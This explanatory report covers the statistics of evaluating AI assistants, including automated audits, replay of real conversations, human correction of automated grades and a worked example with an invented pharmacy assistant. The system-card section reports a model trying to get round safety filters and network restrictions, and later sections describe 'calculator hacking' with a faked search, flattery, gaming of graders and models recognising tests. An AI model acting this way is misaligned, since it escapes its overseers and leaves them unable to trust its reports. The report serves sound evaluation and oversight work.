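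Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by scoring 40 transcripts themselves. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. Agreement was best at the two ends of the scale, where it matters most for a measure based on a cutoff. They had refined the judge's instructions partly by using that model's mistakes, which may have put other judges at a disadvantage. With Petri, two sets of scores from the same judge on the same transcripts typically had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85, and GPT-5 seemed to score OpenAI's models too favourably.

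They also planted ten odd behaviours in models through hidden instructions, to test whether Bloom could distinguish these models from unaltered ones. It succeeded for nine. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model already showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour someone has defined in advance. Bloom is less suitable for checking facts or code, because the judge may not have the right answer, so it would be a poor way to look for wrong storage times or drug doses.

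### Why a failure found by search has no known rate

One transcript of a real failure proves that the assistant can fail in that way, however many good responses it gives elsewhere. But the transcript doesn't show how often users will encounter the failure, because a search for failures covers a different mix of situations than real use does.

Importance sampling can correct for its use of an altered copy because the developer can calculate the probability of every response under both the original model and the copy. A search can't be corrected in the same way because nobody knows how often real users create the auditor's scenarios. Suppose an assistant fails in 30 of 100 searched conversations. At ChatGPT's scale in mid-2025, the failure would occur 780,000 times a day if users created such a situation in one message out of a thousand, but only 78 times a day if they did so in one out of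 ten million.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) supports this reading. It warns that absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could plausibly bring out a behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". The scores are more useful for comparing models on the same scenarios. But Gupta and colleagues found that the ranking of four Claude models on one behaviour still changed considerably with how much the evaluating model reasoned, though Sonnet 4.5 almost always ranked as the least biased.

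An auditor's messages also differ from those of real users. When Anthropic compared them with messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. In the second version of Petri, a classifier flags implausible messages for the auditor to rewrite, and the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. These changes cut the median rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by 47%. But several models took fewer drastic actions on their own, and the transcripts suggested that some had overlooked the opportunity among the added routine material.

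A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because it may not bring out a behaviour that the model has. One behaviour that Gupta and colleagues planted was growing more and more cheerful during a conversation. The altered model scored only about one point higher than the normal one when GPT-5 played the user, but about six points higher when other models did. Jones and colleagues likewise note that automated searches for harmful prompts can miss failures that users will meet and find others too unusual ever to occur.

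### Choosing between sampling, extrapolation and search

| Method | What the developer needs | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Prompts from real use | A failure rate with a margin of error, or an upper bound if nothing fails | Failures too rare for the sample |
| Extrapolation | Prompts from real use and a failure probability for each | A rough forecast for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts | Isolated failures on kinds of prompt absent from the test |
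| Search | A suspected failure and a capable auditor | That a failure can happen, and often what sets it off | Failures that nobody thought to look for |

A failure that affects one message in 100,000 would have affected 26,000 messages a day at ChatGPT's scale in mid-2025. A developer would need to test about 300,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 prompts, the developer might be able to predict the failure by extrapolation, but only if milder forms of it appear among them. If somebody suspects the failure, a search could find it in an afternoon.

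The developer can then estimate the failure rate by counting how often prompts of that kind appear in the usage logs and sampling responses to a random selection of them. If one conversation in 20,000 includes such a prompt and the assistant fails in 30% of those, the failure occurs about once in 67,000 conversations.

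## Designing a systematic evaluation of a fine-tuned assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain has fine-tuned an assistant to answer customers' questions in English and Spanish (the company and its results are invented). Before launch, it wants to know how often the assistant fails, on which questions, and whether a customer who asks twice gets equally good answers. One test can measure all three if the company samples prompts from every stratum, rewords them, collects several responses to each wording and has people check some of the grades.

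### Requirements, strata and prompts

The company starts by writing down what the assistant has to do, in terms specific enough to grade. For example, two pharmacists would usually agree on whether a response met the requirement "Ask for a child's age and weight before giving a dose", whereas "Be careful with medicines" is too vague.

Even experts disagree when grading criteria are vague. Granqvist and colleagues had five researchers grade 30 of ChatInvent's answers on four criteria. The researchers agreed fairly well on whether an answer was complete, but much less on whether it was relevant, clear or within the assistant's intended scope. On scope, the number of answers marked "below target" ranged from one to 13 depending on the grader, so a failure rate based on such a vague criterion mostly reflects who did the grading.

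The company should also decide in advance what failure rate it will accept for each requirement. It might tolerate one clumsy message in 20 about a late delivery, but not one wrong dose in 1,000.

Next, the company sorts a sample of customers' messages into 40 strata, such as delivery times, side effects and doses for children, and splits some of these by language. One stratum holds the messages that fit nowhere else, so that odd requests stay in the test. The company draws 25 messages at random from each stratum, no more than one per conversation, and keeps any earlier messages the assistant would have seen. A company without logs can use messages from a small pilot, but its estimates of how common each stratum is will be rough.

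Staff then write three rewordings of each prompt, including misspelled and half-finished versions like those customers type, and a second person checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

### Responses, grades and side-by-side votes

The assistant answers each of the four wordings five times, using the sampling settings that customers will have. Lowering the randomness would mean testing behaviour that customers never see, and it can also make the results less steady, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose a model's success rates on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the randomness is removed, the model always picks its more probable answer, so every success rate becomes either 0 or 1 and the variance between questions triples.

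An automated judge marks each response against a rubric, giving a separate pass or fail for each requirement. The rubric includes any facts the judge needs, such as a medicine's maximum dose.

A rubric doesn't show which of two acceptable answers customers would rather read, so the company still needs a preference evaluation. It can ask people to choose between the new and old versions' responses to each of the 1,000 original prompts. If 21% of the votes are ties, Lee's formula implies that the other 790 are enough to reliably detect a win rate of about 56%, before any weighting by traffic. The company should use the votes only to choose between versions that both meet the requirements.

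### What 20,000 responses are worth

The test produces 40 × 25 × 4 × 5 = 20,000 responses but has only 1,000 independent prompts. Responses to one prompt tend to pass or fail together, so the earlier formula for groups of similar prompts applies here too. With m responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is larger than for independent responses by a factor of

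1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This is the design effect. Here m is 20, counting all the wordings and samples.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Independent responses that 20,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 6,900 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 20 | 1,000 |

The correlation shows whether an assistant's failures recur on the same prompts. It is 0 for Assistant C, which can fail on any prompt, and 1 for Assistant D, which always fails on the same ones.

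Suppose the pharmacy's assistant fails 5% of the time, ρ is 0.5 and the strata are equally common. An analyst who treats the 20,000 responses as independent gets a standard error of 0.15 percentage points and a 95% interval from 4.7% to 5.3%. The correct standard error is 0.50 points, which gives an interval from 4.0% to 6.0%.

One response per prompt would have given a standard error of 0.69 points, so the other 19,000 responses add little precision to the average. They are worth collecting because they show whether failures come from particular prompts, particular wordings or chance.

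In practice nobody knows ρ beforehand. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take the correlation from the data. If sᵢ is the mark for response i, s̄ is the average of all n marks and SE₀ is the standard error for independent responses, then

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different responses to the same prompt. When responses to a prompt fail together, most of these products are positive and the error grows. If every prompt has the same number of responses, there is an easier way to get practically the same result: average the 20 marks for each prompt, then calculate an ordinary standard error from the 1,000 averages.

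On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was just over three times the ordinary one. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a free software library for such calculations, the statistical methods had existed for decades, and evaluators mainly lacked convenient tools.

### Why high-stakes strata need more prompts

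Each stratum has 500 responses but only 25 prompts. If no response fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/25, or 12%, on the stratum's failure rate (the exact figure is 11.3%). If all prompts were equally likely to produce failures, 500 clean responses would reduce the upper bound to 0.6%. But ρ can't be estimated without any failures, so the company can't rule out an assistant that always fails on a few kinds of question. If the assistant always gives the wrong dose on 5% of the questions in a stratum, a sample of 25 prompts has a 28% chance of missing the problem.

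That may be good enough for questions about delivery times but not for doses. The company can move its effort without collecting more responses:

| Strata | Prompts in each | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Upper bound if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 high-stakes | 300 | 4 (2 wordings × 2 samples) | 6,000 | 1% |
| 35 others | 25 | 16 (4 wordings × 4 samples) | 14,000 | 12% |

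The total is still 20,000, but it now comes from 2,375 prompts. The company has to find and check the extra prompts, and it learns less about how answers to any one dosing question vary. The company then weights each stratum by its share of real traffic to estimate the overall failure rate.

### Correcting automated grades with a human audit

People can't grade all 20,000 responses, but they can grade a random subset, and the company can use their marks to correct the automated judge's average. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard method, prediction-powered inference, as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. For a failure rate, the estimate is

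(average automated mark on all responses) + (average of human mark minus automated mark on the audited responses),

where a mark is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

Suppose that after the launch the judge grades one response from each of 20,000 conversations and fails 8% of them. Pharmacists audit 500 of these responses, chosen at random. The judge had failed 45 of the 500, and the pharmacists fail 30, including 27 that the judge had also failed. The average difference between the pharmacists' marks and the judge's is (30 − 45)/500, or −3 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 8% − 3% = 5%. The pharmacists' marks alone would have given 6%. The corrected figure is lower because the judge failed 9% of the audited responses but only 8% overall, which suggests that the audit sample included slightly too many bad responses.

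A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the automated marks count by multiplying them by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ = 0 leaves out the automated marks, and λ = 1 gives the plain method. With very many automated marks, the best weight is the covariance between human and automated marks divided by the variance of the automated marks. Here that ratio is about 0.59.

| Method | Failure rate | Standard error (percentage points) | Human labels that would be as precise alone |
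|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists' marks only | 6.0% | 1.06 | 500 |
| Plain correction, λ = 1 | 5.0% | 0.91 | 680 |
| PPI++, λ = 0.59 | 5.4% | 0.75 | 1,000 |

With enough automated marks, the plain method saves human labels only if the difference between human and automated marks varies less than the human marks do. For a failure rate p, the automated judge and people must disagree on less than roughly p(1 − p) of responses. At a failure rate of 1%, a judge that disagrees with people on 2% of responses makes the plain estimate worse than using human marks alone. PPI++ avoids this by giving a poor judge little weight. If human and automated marks have correlation r, PPI++ saves about r² of the human labels, which is half of them in this example.

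Automated labels save much less human labeling when the labels are preference votes. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched about 68% of human choices in roughly 55,000 comparisons. If these were two-way choices split evenly, r would be about 0.37 and PPI++ would save only 13% of the human votes. The plain method would need more human votes than using no automated labels at all. The paper proposes using automated labels only for comparisons where a classifier predicts that the judge and people will agree.

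The responses to audit have to be chosen at random, because pharmacists who checked only those the judge marked as failures would never see the three failures it missed. The method also treats the auditors' verdicts as correct, so they need time and reference books to catch confident false statements. With 500 audits across 40 strata, each stratum gets about 12, too few to correct its rate individually.

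The savings would also be smaller on the original test set, because its 20,000 responses come from only 1,000 prompts, which makes the automated average less certain.

### Comparing versions and watching live traffic

After each update, the company runs the test again and compares the versions prompt by prompt. Both versions usually find the same prompts hard, and taking differences removes this shared variation. If each version's failure rate has a standard error of 0.50 points, the difference between the rates would have a standard error of 0.71 points if the two tests were unrelated. If the versions' results on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.50 points.

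With 40 strata, some will seem to get worse by chance. At the 5% significance level, the company should expect two false alarms even if nothing has changed, and it has an 87% chance of at least one if the strata are independent. It can check each alarm on new prompts from that stratum before delaying a release.

Live traffic shows whether the mix of questions has shifted since the company set its weights. If the stratum for messages that fit no other stratum grows from 2% to 8% of traffic, customers have found a new use for the assistant, and that use needs its own stratum.

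### Tests built from published specifications

Some developers publish the behaviour they want, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, and evaluators can use these documents as lists of requirements. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 prompts that cover 225 of the Model Spec's clauses. In one prompt, a developer has told the assistant to answer only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three to choose from. A response passes only if it consists of one haiku. Researchers reviewed every prompt and rubric, and checked the rubrics on sample responses that people had already labelled.

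GPT-5 Thinking then graded each model's responses. GPT-4o complied with the specification on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

This comes close to the design in its requirements and rubrics, but it has too few prompts to estimate failure rates by stratum. It averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and even a clause with three prompts and no failures has an upper bound of 63% on its failure rate. The grader scores each response five times and takes the median, which makes the grading steadier but doesn't measure how the model's responses to the same prompt vary. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores aren't weighted by importance or real use. They also published no margins of error with the overall scores. If the prompts are independent, the difference between 89% and 87% has a standard error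 of about 1.9 points before any reduction from pairing, so it is weak evidence that the later model is worse.

Outsiders can run such tests too. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) used a model to write prompts for more than 100 published statements about desired behaviour and tested 16 models from six developers. It found gaps of up to 20% in "three-way consistency", the agreement between a developer's specification, its model's responses and its own model's judgement of those responses. This measure doesn't show whether a model answers the same prompt equally well twice. A developer can't easily dismiss its own model as a hostile judge, but the judge may share the faults of the model it grades.

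GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* concludes that significant gaps remain in the evidence that models follow their specifications.

### Tests that replay real conversations

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI described a test that uses real prompts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took random ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. After the launch, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check the test's forecasts. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four launches between August 2025 and March 2026.

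The forecasts were useful but uneven. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in how common a type of prohibited content was, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted seven. For GPT-5.4, though, the replay did no better overall than assuming that every failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

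Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the software that served users. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since changed the sampling software.

The pharmacy could copy much of this method, including the public check on its own forecasts. But the researchers generated only one new response per conversation and did not reword the users' messages, so their rates can't distinguish an assistant like C from one like D. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. They also reported rates by type of misbehaviour rather than by type of prompt. An honest mistake about a drug dose would probably not fall under any of their 20 types.

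### What system cards report

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has more than 190 pages, with results on harmful requests, child safety, mental health, elections, autonomous tasks and honesty. It also reports that, during real work inside the company, monitoring detected the model trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. This figure excludes any attempts that the monitoring missed.

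The card also reports that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than the previous Opus model but invented facts slightly more often. Both can happen if a model declines fewer questions. If a developer published only accuracy, readers would see the improvement but not the increase in invented facts.

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The card's sections are organized by type of risk and ability, and none is devoted to whether ordinary prompts get equally good answers when users repeat or reword them. Some of the tests do include repeats. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the card, Anthropic's automated audit ran 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios. Two sessions per scenario would be enough to estimate how much of the variation in results comes from the scenarios and how much from chance.

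### Cost and privacy

The automated grading is the cheap part of this evaluation, even for a small company. At the 1.3 cents per comparison that Bansal and colleagues paid in 2023, 20,000 grades would cost about $260, although a stronger judge would cost more. If checking a rewording takes a minute and auditing a response takes five, 3,000 rewordings and 500 audits take about 92 hours.

A company that can't spare the time should reduce the number of responses per prompt before it reduces the number of prompts. It could collect all 20 responses for 100 randomly chosen prompts and one response for each of the other 900. With 2,900 responses in total, the standard error of the overall failure rate would be about 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.5, and the company would still learn how consistent the assistant is on the 100 prompts.

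Privacy is a harder problem because the most informative prompts are the ones customers least expect strangers to read. For the replay study, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It automatically removed identifying information and published only aggregate results. Excluding people who opt out also narrows the sample. People with embarrassing medical questions may be more likely to opt out, in which case the test covers their questions poorly.

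Outside researchers can't see such logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the replay with about 100,000 public conversations from WildChat. For three recent GPT-5 models, the predicted failure rates were off by a factor of roughly three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures linked to tools and long tasks than for other failures, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats from 2023 and 2024. Public logs can therefore give a rough idea of common failures in conversation. But they would contain few questions about a particular pharmacy's services, so the company might do better to pay volunteers for their questions.

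### Failures that no rubric mentions

A rubric can only detect faults that someone thought to include in it. For example, the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update may prevent the same mistake, but they won't detect a different kind of fault.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking open questions as well. Sheahan and Carroll gave a judge 10,000 responses from each of 15 models and asked whether anything in them seemed misaligned, without providing a list of faults. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated search tool, the two methods produced nearly identical rankings. The researchers caution that both methods may mostly measure general quality. Open questions produce less consistent grades than a narrow rubric, so they are better for discovering faults than for estimating how often those faults occur.

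In another study, OpenAI had models search real past conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened, then look for a cause. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. This method is well suited to finding faults that annoy people, but it would probably have missed much of GPT-4o's flattery, because flattered users are often pleased.

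Before each launch, as a simple precaution, the pharmacy can have staff read a few hundred random responses without the rubric and describe anything that bothers them. If two readers independently complain about the same thing, the company can write a requirement for it and regrade the responses it already has.

### Training towards the test and recognising it

Once a model has to pass a test to launch, its developers will train it to pass. This is fine if the model learns to ask for a child's weight whenever a dosing question requires it. If it learns to ask only on the 25 dosing prompts in the test, its score will improve without any benefit to customers.

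The company can detect this by reusing half its prompts to compare versions and replacing the other half with new ones each time. Suppose the assistant gives one response to each prompt and fails on 3% of 500 old prompts and 8% of 500 new ones. The five-point difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the developers have trained towards the old prompts or customers' questions have become harder, and running an earlier version on both sets would help show which.

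A model can also learn what graders like. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour. The human audit helps with this problem, provided the auditors don't see the automated marks first.

Models that recognise a test are a more serious problem, since they may not behave as well with customers. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity suggested that it could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects have again been modest so far. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests were by giving whole conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each was a test.

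| Source of the conversations | Share classified as tests |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% |
| Six groups of conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Its success shows that a model can recognise these tests when asked, but not that it behaves differently because of them. Real prompts clearly contain fewer such signs. In the pharmacy's design, the original customer messages should look natural, but tidy machine-written rewordings might not. The company could run both through a similar detector and rewrite any wording it flags as a likely test.

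Replay is harder for an assistant that uses tools, because the developer can't let an untested model change real orders or files. For coding tasks inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies. At first, a detector comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after the researchers gave the imitating model access to more information, including the original session, the code and records of past tool replies.

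After the launch, the company can also score live traffic with the same rubric, judge and weights, and compare the results with those from the test. A much higher failure rate in live traffic could mean that the assistant had recognised the test. It could also mean that the test software differed from the live system. Such differences caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's replay, so the company should rule them out first.
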